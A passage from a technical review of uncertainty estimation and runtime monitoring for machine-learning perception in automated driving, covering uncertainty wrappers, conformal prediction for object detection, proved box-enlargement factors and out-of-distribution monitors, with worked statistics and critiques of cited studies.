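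Low bounds need a lot of data. At 99.9% confidence, a bound of 10⁻⁵ takes about 691,000 error-free cases, and 10⁻⁶ takes about 6.9 million. One error raises the first figure to about 923,000. These numbers apply to each leaf separately. If a kind of weather makes up one case in a thousand, its leaf would need about 691 million cases of ordinary driving to reach 10⁻⁵.

Engineers can shorten this by seeking out the rare weather. Each leaf has its own count, so extra foggy images do not distort the bound for clear days. They do not distort the bound for fog either, if they resemble the fog that the vehicle will meet. But collecting more data will not help if the detector misses several percent of people in fog, because it will not produce 691,000 error-free cases. In rare and difficult conditions, a wrapper will therefore usually output a high u, which correctly reflects the evidence, and the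 system will have to operate without relying on the detector.

The confidence level also applies to each leaf separately. With 50 leaves at 99.9% each, the chance that at least one bound is too low can be as high as 5%. Designers who want 99.9% for the whole tree need about 99.998% for each leaf, which raises the number of error-free cases a leaf needs for a bound of 10⁻⁵ from 691,000 to almost 1.1 million.

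### What counts as a case

The binomial formula assumes independent cases, but frames from a video are not independent. If a detector finds a pedestrian in one frame, it will probably find the same pedestrian in the next. *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (Groß, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) extends the wrapper to image series, using German traffic sign data with about 30 images of each sign. At that rate, 200 error-free images could come from only seven signs. If the model always gets either all images of a sign right or all of them wrong, the 200 images amount to only seven independent cases, and the bound at 99.9% confidence is 63% instead of 3.4%.

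Real data should lie between these extremes, but published case counts can overstate the evidence. The traffic-sign calibration data contained 329,280 images, made from 392 series by adding artificial rain, dirt and darkness in 28 combinations. The blood-cell wrappers had 2.3 million calibration cases from 33 people. Gerber and colleagues kept each simulated drive entirely within either the calibration or the evaluation data, which makes the evaluation fair but does not make the calibration frames independent.

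The blood donors were also all healthy, while the paper suggests using the cell counts to diagnose immune disorders. A bound calculated from healthy donors may not hold for patients, even if it is based on many cells. A scope check could flag such patients as out of scope, but this wrapper had none because all the study's samples came from the intended scope.

Wrong labels are another problem, which more data does not solve. In an example from Kläs and colleagues, a vehicle may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs, at a confidence level of 99.99%. With 100,000 test images, it passes if it misses fewer than 149. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, then in the worst case every wrong label hides a miss. The label error rate therefore has to be added to the upper bound estimated from the test, and the limit drops to fewer than 64 misses. By the same reasoning, a bound of 10⁻⁵ would need fewer than one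 wrong label in 100,000, as well as the 691,000 error-free cases.

### Choosing and reading the conditions

A leaf's bound applies to the average error rate across the cases in the leaf. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians on dry nights, and the tree has one leaf for all of them. If one pedestrian in ten wears dark clothes, the detector might miss 41% of those and 1% of the rest. The leaf's bound is statistically correct, but it is far too low for anyone in dark clothes. The tree can separate these groups only if an engineer thought of clothing as a factor and found a way to measure it.

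The blood-cell study shows how much the choice of factors can matter. Jöckel and colleagues first used only the measured brightness of a cell's markers. For lymphocytes, a kind of white blood cell, this gave a Brier score of 0.00311 against a variance of 0.00468. Adding the model's own output as a factor improved the score to 0.00286, and adding a measure of how many similar cells the sample contained improved it further. For B cells and T cells, where the model already made few errors, none of the additional factors helped. Ranking the cells by brightness did not seem to help for any type. The team had to find out by trial which factors helped for each cell type.

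On the road, the system also has to read the factors correctly. An imperfect sensor is acceptable if engineers calibrate the wrapper with that same sensor's readings. The detector in the earlier example is wrong in 5% of clear images and 30% of foggy ones, and one image in five is foggy. If the fog sensor overlooks a tenth of the fog, the detector's error rate in images reported as clear is 5.6%. A wrapper calibrated with the sensor's readings gives this estimate because its calibration data for clear images includes the overlooked fog. Perfect weather labels would exclude that fog, so the wrapper would estimate about 5% and be overconfident. Both estimates are far below the true 30% error rate in the overlooked fog.

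Gerber and colleagues took their factors from the simulator, which recorded the exact fog, rain and sun position, and each pedestrian's distance and how much of the person was hidden. Their results therefore show what a wrapper can do with perfect readings. A real car would do worse, and it has no measured distance for a pedestrian the detector missed. It could instead look up the miss rate for every distance at which someone might be standing.

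The test set in the stop-sign example contains only images with a stop sign, so the result bounds the chance that the recogniser misses a sign that is there. This is easily confused with the chance that a sign is there when the recogniser reports none, which the result does not bound. For example, if a detector misses 30% of people in fog and someone is on the road ahead 1% of the time, the chance that someone is there when the detector reports no one is about 0.3%. Designers need to know which of these two probabilities a wrapper supplies before the system compares it with a threshold.

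### Comparison with estimates from inside the model

In 2021, Jöckel and Kläs compared wrappers with deep ensembles. Gerber and colleagues report that the study covered problems models face in real settings, such as limited training data, and that Jöckel and Kläs concluded wrappers are especially useful there. This is plausible, since a network's estimates of its own errors are likely to be poor when it was trained on little data, while a wrapper needs only enough cases to count the errors. But Jöckel and Kläs were testing their own method, and a result for traffic signs or pedestrians in one setting may not hold in others.

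A wrapper can also have the advantage of more information, because it often receives a rain sensor reading or a GPS position that the network never gets. A comparison would have to give both estimators the same information to show whether being outside the model matters. Designers can also combine the two. The blood-cell wrappers improved when they used the model's output as a factor, and a tree could use an ensemble's disagreement in the same way.

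A safety assessor can check a wrapper's estimate more easily than an ensemble's, because it comes from one path through a tree and two counts rather than from millions of weights. If the tree gives a lower u for heavy rain than for light rain, an expert can notice that this is odd and look at the cases behind it. The drawback is that a wrapper gives the same estimate for every image in a leaf, while an ensemble's estimate can change when a particular pedestrian looks strange.

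### Jumps between leaves

Because a tree sorts by fixed cut-offs, u can jump when a reading barely changes. If the tree splits at 15 metres, u might be 4% for a pedestrian at 14.9 metres and 12% for one at 15.1 metres. Both bounds are valid for their groups, but a noisy distance sensor could make the estimate flip between them.

Gerber and colleagues tried five ways to smooth these jumps. A random forest averages many trees, each trained on a random selection of the data, so their cut-offs fall in different places. A fuzzy tree sends each case down several branches with different weights. At 15 metres it might give each side half the weight and output 8%. A soft tree does the same with weights that follow an S-shaped curve. The other two methods average several fuzzy trees or several soft trees. The team calibrated and tested all five the same way as the plain tree, whose scores are in the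 first row.

| Method | Brier score | Resolution | Unreliability | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0.122 | 0.082 | 0.0007 | below 0.0001 |
| Random forest | 0.119 | 0.196 | 0.113 | 0.059 |
| Fuzzy tree | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.123 | 0.076 |
| Forest of fuzzy trees | 0.138 | 0.199 | 0.134 | 0.086 |
| Soft tree | 0.162 | 0.203 | 0.162 | 0.107 |
| Group of soft trees | 0.163 | 0.203 | 0.163 | 0.108 |

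The paper concludes that smoothing improves resolution but worsens reliability, and that the forest's overconfidence makes it less attractive than the plain tree despite its slightly better Brier score. The last three columns probably do not support these conclusions. A smooth method gives almost every case its own value of u, so unless the evaluation bins the values, nearly every case forms its own group and the resolution looks perfect. The soft tree's resolution of 0.203, equal to the whole variance, fits this explanation. In a group of one, every wrong output also counts as overconfidence unless its u was exactly 100%. A fair comparison would sort the estimates of all six methods into the same bins.

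The Brier score itself does not depend on grouping. By that measure the forest was 2% better than the tree, the fuzzy tree 11% worse and the soft tree 33% worse, so smoothing brought little or no gain in accuracy. Smoothing also weakens the statistical argument, because the bound in a leaf comes from counting errors in one group of cases, and a weighted average of several bounds does not correspond to any such group. Explaining one estimate from a fuzzy or soft tree eight levels deep can require looking at 256 leaves, compared with one for the plain tree.

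Smoothing also has limited value for a system that compares u with a fixed threshold, because its response still switches abruptly at the threshold. A smooth estimate is more useful where the system adjusts something gradually, such as its speed.

### A running estimate for each situation

A wrapper's counts stay fixed after calibration. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, describe a framework that continues to count during operation, for instance while a detector runs in shadow mode, with its outputs recorded but not used for driving. Engineers list conditions such as weather and time of day, and every combination of them forms a situation. For a situation with r successes and s failures, the framework's standard settings give

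expected success rate = (r + 1) / (r + s + 2)

uncommitted share = 2 / (r + s + 2)

The uncommitted share starts at 1 and shrinks as evidence accumulates. Herd and colleagues call it uncertainty, but unlike u, it depends only on the number of cases, not on how many were errors.

They first simulated eight situations with known failure rates, and after 5,000 rounds the estimates were close to the true values. They then trained a YOLOv12 detector on BDD100K, a large and varied set of driving images, and counted the people it found and missed in the validation images.

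| Situation | Found | Missed | Expected recall | Uncommitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All situations pooled | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.653 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.581 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.250 | 0.083 |

The pooled recall is 0.653, but recall in fog at dawn or dusk is only about 0.25. Although that group contains only 22 people, the drop is probably real, unless most of them appear together in a few images. If the true recall were 0.65 and the 22 were independent, the detector would find five or fewer of them only about once in 16,000 tries. The size of the drop is much less certain. At 99.9% confidence, a wrapper's upper bound on the miss probability in this group would be 96%, compared with the 75% that the expected recall implies.

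With so few cases, the starting assumption also matters. When Herd and colleagues varied the success rate assumed before seeing any data from 0.1 to 0.9, the expected recall changed by less than 0.001 in clear daylight, but rose from 0.217 to 0.283 in fog at dawn or dusk. The effect is largest where there is almost no data. The validation set contained one truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it, which gives an expected recall of 0.33. A situation with no data gets 0.5. A wrapper would set u at 100% in both cases, which is safer for a system that has to act on the estimate. An expected rate from CUBICS should be used only together with its uncommitted share.

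The uncommitted share can also be set by hand. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same calculus to a cone detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The counts alone give an uncommitted share of 0.0008, which the method then raises to reflect doubts about the quality of the test data. The uncommitted share is a sensible place to record such doubts, but how much to raise it is a matter of judgement.

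A fixed grid of situations uses data less efficiently than a wrapper's tree. Ten conditions with two values each make 1,024 situations, many with almost no data, whereas a tree splits only where error rates differ. CUBICS also gives old and new observations equal weight, so its estimates react slowly if the detector's performance changes. Counting missed people on the road requires another source to confirm that a person was there; the BDD100K test used human labels.

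In the test most important for practical use, Herd and colleagues simulated a classifier that mislabels the weather by moving between 0% and 50% of the clear-daylight cases into other situations. The expected recall rose moderately for snow at night, which already had plenty of cases, while even small amounts of misplaced data had a visible effect for fog at dawn. They nevertheless conclude that such mistakes mainly blur the differences between situations and do not lead to overconfidence, because the uncertainty rises as more cases are misplaced.

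Under the framework's own formulas, however, the estimate for fog becomes both wrong and more confident if 1% of the clear-daylight cases end up in the fog group. The group gains about 28 people found and 15 missed, which raises its expected recall from 0.25 to 0.51 and lowers its uncommitted share from 0.083 to 0.030.

This can happen even when the classifier makes no mistake. When the situation is unclear, CUBICS divides each observation among the possible situations according to their probability. If the system assigns 99% probability to clear daylight and 1% to fog at dawn, then every hundred people seen on a clear day add one person to the fog count. Over 4,242 people, that is the same 1% as before. Neither the simulation nor the recall figures tested this rule, since both treated the situation as known. A more cautious rule would count a success toward a rare and dangerous condition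 only when the system assigns that condition a probability close to 100%.

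## Conformal prediction and boxes with a coverage guarantee

In conformal prediction, the designer chooses an error rate, such as 1%, and the method makes the model's output less precise until it meets that rate. An uncertainty wrapper instead leaves the output unchanged and estimates how often such outputs are wrong. For a pedestrian detected at 20 metres, a wrapper might give an uncertainty of 8%, while conformal prediction might give a range from 18.2 to 21.8 metres that has a 99% chance of containing the true distance. For a class label, conformal prediction gives a set such as "pedestrian or cyclist".

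### How split conformal prediction works

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the theory of the method. Its simplest version, split conformal prediction, has four steps:

1. Engineers train the model on one part of the data and hold back the rest for calibration.
2. For each of the n calibration cases they calculate a score, which is higher the worse the output fits the truth. For a distance, the score can be the absolute error.
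3. They sort the scores and take the k-th smallest, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up and α is the chosen error rate. This score is q.
4. For a new input, the system outputs every value whose score would be at most q. With absolute errors, this is the estimate plus or minus q.

Suppose the calibration data contain 999 pedestrians and α is 1%. Then k is 0.99 × 1,000 = 990, so the margin is the 990th smallest error. If that error is 1.8 metres, every estimate gets a margin of 1.8 metres on each side.

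The proof only involves ranking the next pedestrian's error together with the 999 others. If nothing sets the new case apart from the old ones, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000. The interval contains the true distance when the rank is 990 or lower, which has a probability of 99%. The errors do not have to follow a normal distribution, and the guarantee holds even for a bad model, although its intervals will be wide.

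Very low error rates need many scores, because the interval is finite only if k is at most n. This requires at least 1/α − 1 scores, which is 99 for an error rate of 1% and 99,999 for 10⁻⁵. At an error rate of 10⁻⁵ with exactly 99,999 scores, q is the largest error in the set, so a single wrong label could determine the width of every interval.

Designers can also limit the guarantee to one kind of error. If the danger is that the detector places a person too far away, the score can be the estimated distance minus the true distance. This gives a lower limit on the true distance, and harmless underestimates do not loosen it.

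### What the guarantee averages over

Conformal prediction guarantees that the next case's true value lies in the output set with a probability of at least 1 − α, averaged over possible next cases and calibration samples. The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the calibration cases and the next case would be equally probable in any order. Independent cases from the same driving conditions are exchangeable. The assumption fails if the calibration data come from summer and the next case from a winter drive, or if the calibration data are 999 video frames of 33 pedestrians and the next frame shows somebody new.

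The coverage guarantee is an average over calibration samples, but a designer has only one sample, and the coverage it gives may be lower. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the actual coverage follows a Beta distribution when cases are independent and no scores are tied. With the 990th of 999 scores, coverage has a mean of 99% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. The true error rate then has a 46% chance of exceeding 1% and a 7% chance of exceeding 1.5%. A designer who wants to be 99.9% confident that the error rate is at most 1% can use the 998th score instead.

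The average over cases can hide a dangerous condition, as in this invented example with fog in 2% of cases:

| Condition | Pedestrians | True distance outside the interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 98,000 | 200 | 99.8% |
| Fog | 2,000 | 800 | 60% |
| All | 100,000 | 1,000 | 99% |

The 99% guarantee holds overall, but in fog the interval is wrong for two people in five. Calculating a separate q for each condition, using only that condition's scores, fixes this. The interval for fog then becomes wider and reaches 99% coverage in fog, provided the calibration data include at least 99 foggy cases.

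The coverage guarantee cannot be extended to every individual input. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that if inputs vary continuously, a method that guarantees 99% coverage for every input, whatever the data distribution, must output an infinitely long interval at least 99% of the time. The calibration data almost never contain the exact input being tested, so the method cannot use them to rule out a large model error on that input.

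Raising overall coverage is a cruder way to protect groups that nobody thought to list, such as pedestrians in dark clothes. If overall coverage is 99.98%, every group that makes up at least 2% of cases has at least 99% coverage, because even if all the errors fell in that group, they would affect at most 1% of it. Coverage that high needs at least 4,999 scores, and it widens the interval for every case.

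### Finding, placing and naming objects

A detector has to find an object, place a box around it and name its class. A plain interval addresses only the box placement. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) calibrates all three tasks. It builds on conformal risk control, which uses a loss between 0 and a maximum B instead of recording only whether a prediction covers the truth. For example, if a detector misses one of four objects in an image, the loss can be 0.25.

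A setting λ controls how cautious the output is, and a higher λ never increases the loss. Engineers choose the lowest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration image i. The added B allows for the worst possible loss on the next image. The expected loss on that image is then at most α, under the same kind of average as before. With losses of 0 or 1, 999 cases and α = 1%, the rule permits nine errors, which leads back to the 990th score.

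In the sequential method, engineers first set the confidence threshold below which the system discards a box, lowering it until the detector keeps enough boxes. They then choose a margin that enlarges the boxes and a cut-off that decides how many class names each box gets. Both depend on which boxes the first step kept, and reusing the same calibration images for dependent choices would normally invalidate the guarantee. Andéol and colleagues restore it by calibrating the margin and cut-off with a slightly stricter confidence threshold than the one the system later uses, so that the system has at least as many boxes as the calibration assumed.

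They tested the method on MS-COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with 2,500 images for calibration and 2,500 for testing. The target was an expected loss of at most 10% for placing and naming together. With DETR, a detector based on the transformer architecture, the measured losses stayed at or very close to their targets. The size of the output depended heavily on the rule that matches each true object to a predicted box:

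| Matching rule | Growth in box size (side length) | Class names per box |
|---|---|---|
| By position | 1.06 times | 44.3 |
| By class | 15.2 times | 1.04 |
| By a mix of both | 1.40 times | 8.7 |

The paper's good headline figures for boxes and for class names come from different matching rules, and no rule in the table achieves both. At a looser target of 20%, the mixed rule did much better, with boxes 1.04 times their original size and an average of 0.9 names per box, which means some boxes got no name.

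The box sizes also depend on what counts as an error. The growth of 1.06 times was obtained with a loss that measures how much of each object's area lies outside its box. When the box had to contain the whole object, the best result was 1.58 times. The stricter loss is the relevant one for collision avoidance, because the part left outside the box might be a person's arm or the end of a lorry.

The guarantee does not cover false alarms. In the 10% setting, the system kept about 26 boxes per image when the loss required at least as many boxes as objects, and 19 when the loss measured the shortfall as a share of the objects. Neither version checks where the boxes are, so three extra boxes on parked cars could offset three missed pedestrians. The placing step does check positions, but it can match several objects to one box, so a missed pedestrian counts as covered if a neighbour's enlarged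 box contains them. That may be enough to keep a car from driving there, although the system has not detected a second person.

Many conformal methods for detection exclude missed objects from their guarantees. According to *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026), a guarantee includes them only if engineers calibrate the confidence threshold or enlarge the boxes enough to cover them. Enlarging boxes fails on images without any box, and in an earlier study of railway signals it could not reach its target for two of three detectors.

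Ries and colleagues, whose variance-based margins raised the overlap with true boxes on the CODA dataset, calibrated only boxes the detector had produced. They set an error rate of 10% for each of a box's four edge coordinates. In the worst case, no two edges of a box are wrong at once, so the guaranteed coverage for the whole box is only 100% − 4 × 10% = 60%. If the errors were independent, coverage would be 66%. They observed coverage between 69% and 77%, which suggests that errors in different edges tend to occur together.

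On KITTI, variance-based margins raised overlap from 75% to 80% compared with fixed margins, but lowered coverage from 75% to 72%. On BDD100K, they raised overlap from 43% to 46% and lowered coverage from 74% to 72%. Another experiment on KITTI combined the boxes with sets of class names and halved the error rate per edge to 5%. Coverage with variance-based margins rose from 76% to 88%, and overlap fell from 77% to 70%. These coverage levels are too low for a safety function. Guaranteeing 99% coverage for the whole box with the same method would require an error rate of 0.25% per edge and at least 399 scores, or 399 per class if classes are calibrated separately.

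The paper's test on CODA shows that recalibrating on local data can preserve coverage when a detector moves to a new setting. The paper presents the test as an example of what happens when exchangeability fails, which is doubtful. Although the detector was trained on BDD100K, the described set-up splits each dataset, including CODA, at random into calibration and test data. The calibration and test cases were therefore exchangeable, and the guarantee should hold however unfamiliar CODA was to the detector. A car that meets unfamiliar conditions without local calibration data does not have this guarantee.

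### Enlarging boxes by a proved factor

Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, enlarge boxes using geometry instead of a statistical guarantee. They assume that the overlap between the predicted and the true box is always at least some value a. They prove that multiplying the predicted box's width and height by

k = (2 − a) / a

around its centre is then always enough to cover the true box, and that no smaller factor would do.

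The worst case is a predicted box that covers only one end of the object. Suppose a car is 2 metres wide and the box covers only its left half, so the overlap is 0.5. The centre of the box is 1.5 metres from the car's right edge, so to reach that edge by expanding around its centre, the box has to grow from 1 metre to 3 metres in width, a factor of 3.

Such cases are rare. The team measured the widening that YOLOv5s, a small detector, needed for cars in a set of simulated driving images:

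| Minimum overlap | Proved factor | Largest factor needed | Average factor needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.26 | 1.08 |
| 0.7 | 1.86 | 1.59 | 1.06 |
| 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.13 | 1.02 |

At an overlap of 0.5, a factor of 3 multiplies the box's area by nine, which could make a free lane appear blocked. A buffer in the motion planner, which chooses the vehicle's path, can replace a small part of this enlargement. For the widest view of a large car, which Schuster and colleagues put at 7.43 metres, a buffer of half a metre on each side lowers the factor only from 3 to 2.87.

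*Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) describes an earlier method that enlarges every box by the largest factor that any training image required. This is close to conformal prediction. If the factor came from 999 held-out boxes, the next enlarged box would cover the true box with a probability of at least 99.9%, provided that all 1,000 boxes were exchangeable. A factor computed from training images does not have this guarantee, because a detector usually makes smaller errors on the images it learned from.

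The proved factor avoids this problem, but it depends entirely on the minimum overlap, which no proof can establish for a learned detector. A missed pedestrian has an overlap of zero and no box to enlarge, and the required factor grows without limit as the minimum overlap a approaches zero. Schuster and colleagues leave missed objects to future work. A designer still needs a statistical estimate of how often the overlap falls below the assumed minimum, and that estimate has to include missed objects.

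### Comparison with a bound for each condition

*Conformal Prediction and Uncertainty Wrapper* (Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues, 2023) examines what statistical guarantees the two approaches can give. Conformal prediction seems to need far less data. It can give a finite interval at an error rate of 10⁻⁵ with 99,999 scores, whereas a wrapper needs about 691,000 error-free cases in a leaf to support the same rate at 99.9% confidence.

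The difference comes entirely from the confidence level. With 99,999 scores, there is a 37% chance that the interval's true error rate is above 10⁻⁵. Reducing this chance to 0.1% while using the largest score as the limit takes about 691,000 scores, as many as the wrapper needs. Calculating q separately for each condition serves the same purpose as the leaves of a wrapper's tree. With both changes, a conformal interval has the same statistical support as a wrapper's bound and needs as much data for each condition.

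An uncertainty wrapper still differs from conformal prediction in its output, because it reports a probability of failure instead of a range. If a detector places 5% of people in fog more than 2 metres too far away, a wrapper has to report an uncertainty of at least 5% for that failure mode, and more data will not lower it. A conformal interval can reach a 1% miss rate by becoming wider, and a planner that accepts ranges can then keep more distance. Conformal intervals therefore suit quantities such as distance or friction, as long as the vehicle can still operate with the wider range.

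A bound for each condition is more useful for missed people because it does not need a box. Lowering the confidence threshold helps only if the detector produced a low-confidence box for that person. A conformal interval of fixed width is the same in fog as in any other condition, so it gives no warning there.

### When conditions drift

Both approaches depend on calibration data that resemble later use. Angelopoulos and colleagues also cover variants for data that change, in which engineers reweight the calibration scores or keep adjusting the intervals during operation.

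Reweighting suits a known change in the mix of conditions. If fog made up 2% of the calibration data but makes up 20% of cases on a new route, each foggy score gets a weight of 10 and each clear score a weight of about 0.8, and the method takes the quantile of the weighted scores. Ries and colleagues suggest weighted conformal prediction as a next step for detectors. Weighting requires a good estimate of the new mix and assumes that the distribution of the detector's errors in fog has not changed. A dirty lens that makes every foggy image worse would violate that assumption.

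Online methods need no estimate of the new mix. After each output, the system compares the interval with the true value, then widens the next interval if the value fell outside or narrows it slightly if the value fell inside. For a target error rate of 1%, the widening step is 99 times as large as the narrowing step, so the two balance when one interval in a hundred misses the true value. This can keep the long-run error rate near the target even if the data change arbitrarily.

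However, the true value has to arrive soon after the output. A car approaching a pedestrian may soon measure the distance accurately enough to check its earlier estimate, but it may never get a true value for a pedestrian that all its sensors missed. A guarantee on the long-run average also allows many errors in a row, for example during the first minutes in fog, before the intervals have widened enough.

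## Detecting inputs the model was not built for

Suppose engineers calibrate an uncertainty wrapper in sunshine and rain, using a rain sensor as its only weather input. If the sensor stays dry on a snowy road, the wrapper selects the leaf for dry weather and outputs the low uncertainty measured for dry conditions. Conformal intervals and calibrated network scores can fail in the same way, because they hold only for inputs that resemble their calibration data. A system therefore needs a separate check, usually called a monitor, to detect inputs that differ from the calibration data.

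*Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin et al., 2025) surveys the available methods. Some monitors are built into the model, as when a network is trained to reject doubtful inputs. Others are separate and examine the model's input, hidden layers or output. An output check might flag a vehicle that appears and disappears between frames, and a second camera can reveal an object that the detector missed. The survey does not name a best method because published results conflict. In one benchmark study it cites, several methods did poorly despite good results in their original papers.

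### Checking the conditions directly

The simplest monitor compares sensor readings with the limits of the operational design domain. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built one for a detector that finds the runway in camera images during landing. It accepts an image only if the aircraft is between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, no more than 4 degrees off to the side, rolled by at most 10 degrees, and within similar limits for three other angles. A car could apply similar rules to its location, daylight, rainfall or lens blockage.

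Such a check can react as soon as a reading arrives, and a location check can warn in advance if the planned route leaves the tested area. When such a check fails, the cause is usually a condition that nobody listed or that no sensor measures. The runway detector's domain also excluded fog and rain, but the data set had no weather readings, so the monitor could not check for them. When the team added fog, blur and noise to the images, the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the check could not detect the change.

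Simple image statistics can fill part of this gap. The team's second monitor calculates the brightness, colour saturation, entropy and amount of edges in each image. It rejects the image if any of the four is extreme compared with the training images, for example in the outermost 1%. This can detect glare or a defective camera. Ferreira and colleagues note that such methods miss new kinds of object; a pedestrian in a lion costume, for example, barely changes any of the four values.

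### Distance in a network's feature space

To compare what images show, a monitor can use a neural network that turns each image into a list of several hundred numbers, called features. Images with similar content tend to have similar features. A simple familiarity score is the cosine similarity

s = (f · m) / (‖f‖ ‖m‖)

where f holds the features of the new image and m the average features of the training images. With two features and m = (3, 4), an image with f = (4, 3) scores 0.96 and one with f = (4, −3) scores 0. A single average describes varied training data poorly, so more elaborate monitors estimate how densely the training images fill each region of the feature space. They reject images that fall in sparse regions.

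*Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (Keser, Orhan et al., 2025) takes features from existing large networks pretrained on broad image collections, so the monitor needs no access to the vehicle's own perception model. In most tests, the familiar images were German street scenes. The next table shows the share of unfamiliar images that passed when the threshold let 95% of familiar images through. Both columns use the same density method and differ only in the network that supplies the features.

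| Unfamiliar images | Grounding DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Real objects on the road | 16% | 54% |
| Artificially inserted objects | 2% | 63% |
| Light artificial fog | 36% | 88% |
| Dense artificial fog | 0% | 70% |
| Real rain | 35% | 67% |
| Real snow | 4% | 38% |

The better monitor far outperformed one based on the entropy of a driving network's own outputs, which failed to flag 88% of the images with real objects. But the result depends heavily on the choice of network, and an engineer cannot test that choice on conditions nobody has foreseen. Even the better network missed about a third of the images with light fog or real rain.

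A feature-space monitor can react within one frame, but it requires running another large network. The threshold in the table would also reject 5% of familiar images, an average of 1.5 false alarms per second at 30 frames per second.

Another version needs less computation because it uses values that the detector already computes. Dario and colleagues' third monitor takes values from the detector's last layer for correct training detections, sorts them into groups and draws the smallest box around each group. It rejects an output whose values fall outside every box. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) points out that training data often contain inputs that the model gets wrong, so it matters that the boxes are built only from correct detections. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) found in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that leaving out the inputs the model gets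 wrong raised the share of errors caught by a box monitor from 75% to 77%, with almost no extra false alarms.

### Reconstruction error

An autoencoder is a network that compresses an image into a short code and then rebuilds the image. If engineers train it only on familiar images, it should rebuild those well and others badly. A monitor calculates the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels and raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold. The monitor can react within one frame.

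*Connected Dependability Cage* (Aslam, Habib and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor based on autoencoders and related networks, which the team tried on a test car in a car park. The monitor flagged a pedestrian lying on the ground, a posture missing from the training data, and the car made an emergency stop. After the team retrained the perception model with the recorded scene, the monitor no longer raised an alarm for that scene. Because the test used only one staged scene, it does not show how often the monitor misses such inputs or raises false alarms, or how the retrained system would handle another person lying somewhere else.

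Small objects are typically hard to detect this way because the error is an average over all pixels. Suppose the average is normally 0.0100, and an unfamiliar object covers 0.5% of the image with ten times the usual error. The average rises only to 0.0105, which ordinary variation could easily hide. A map of the error across the image avoids this averaging, but the monitor must then judge many regions, which creates more chances of a false alarm. Ferreira and colleagues add that two networks trained on the same data may learn different features. The autoencoder may therefore rebuild an image well even though the detector fails on it.

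### Comparing a window of recent inputs

SafeML, which Aslansefat and colleagues introduced in 2020, compares a group of recent inputs with the training data. During development, engineers store a cumulative distribution for each feature, which gives the share of training values at or below any given value. On the road, the system collects inputs in a buffer, calculates the same curve for them and measures how far apart the two curves are. One such measure is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest vertical gap between the curves:

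D = max |F_training(x) − F_window(x)|, taken over all values x

For example, suppose 50% of the training images and 70% of the images taken at dusk have a brightness of 100 or less. If the gap is no larger at any other brightness, D is 0.2.

Even when nothing has changed, a small window differs from the training data by chance. With n independent inputs and a very large training set, D exceeds about 1.63/√n only 1% of the time, so this can serve as the threshold. After a sudden change, the window fills with new inputs gradually. Once m of its n inputs are new, the expected gap is about m/n of the full distance D. Ignoring chance variation, it reaches the threshold when

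m = 1.63 √n / D

If this gives an m larger than n, the change is too small for the window to detect reliably. At 30 frames per second, the delays are:

| Window | Threshold | Large change (D = 0.6) | Moderate change (D = 0.2) | Small change (D = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 frames (1 s) | 0.30 | 0.5 s | not detected | not detected |
| 120 frames (4 s) | 0.15 | 1.0 s | 3.0 s | not detected |
| 480 frames (16 s) | 0.07 | 2.0 s | 6.0 s | 11.9 s |

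Making the window four times as long halves the smallest change it can detect but doubles the delay in detecting larger changes. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 42 metres in three seconds.

Real frames are not independent, which causes false alarms. A car waiting at a red light fills its buffer with almost identical images. If they all have the same brightness, D is at least 0.5, however familiar that brightness is. Taking frames further apart reduces this problem but lengthens the delay. *Q-SafeML* (2025) still lists setting the threshold as a challenge for SafeML. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (2021), which describes a commercial tool that uses the same distance, presents the threshold as easy to set, but this seems less accurate for a moving vehicle.

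*Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos et al., 2022) gives a procedure for choosing both settings. The researchers first calculate how many samples a statistical test needs to detect a difference of the expected size. In their driving simulation, the test needed at most 91 samples, and they raised this to 120 frames, or four seconds. They base the threshold on the distance between the training data and inputs the model misclassified during development.

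The simulated task was to classify drivers as safe, moderate or dangerous, so it did not test camera perception. For one model, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance from the training data averaged 0.019 for correctly classified inputs and 0.083 for misclassified ones. These figures come from sorting the whole test set by correctness, which a car cannot do on the road. In a window of 120 independent frames, chance alone produces an average distance of about 0.08, close to the figure for misclassified inputs. This may explain why Kolmogorov–Smirnov was the only one of the four distance measures tested that had no suitable threshold. The other three worked for moderate drivers but much less well for dangerous ones.

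On traffic signs, the distances completely separated correct from incorrect outputs. However, most of the incorrect outputs came from a class of sign that the team had deliberately excluded, so the result mainly shows that SafeML can detect a new class. Fraunhofer IESE's *Dealing with uncertainties of Machine Learning components (Part 1)* (2024) also reports larger distances for artificially corrupted images of signs and people, but it does not test whether the model was wrong on them.

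### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

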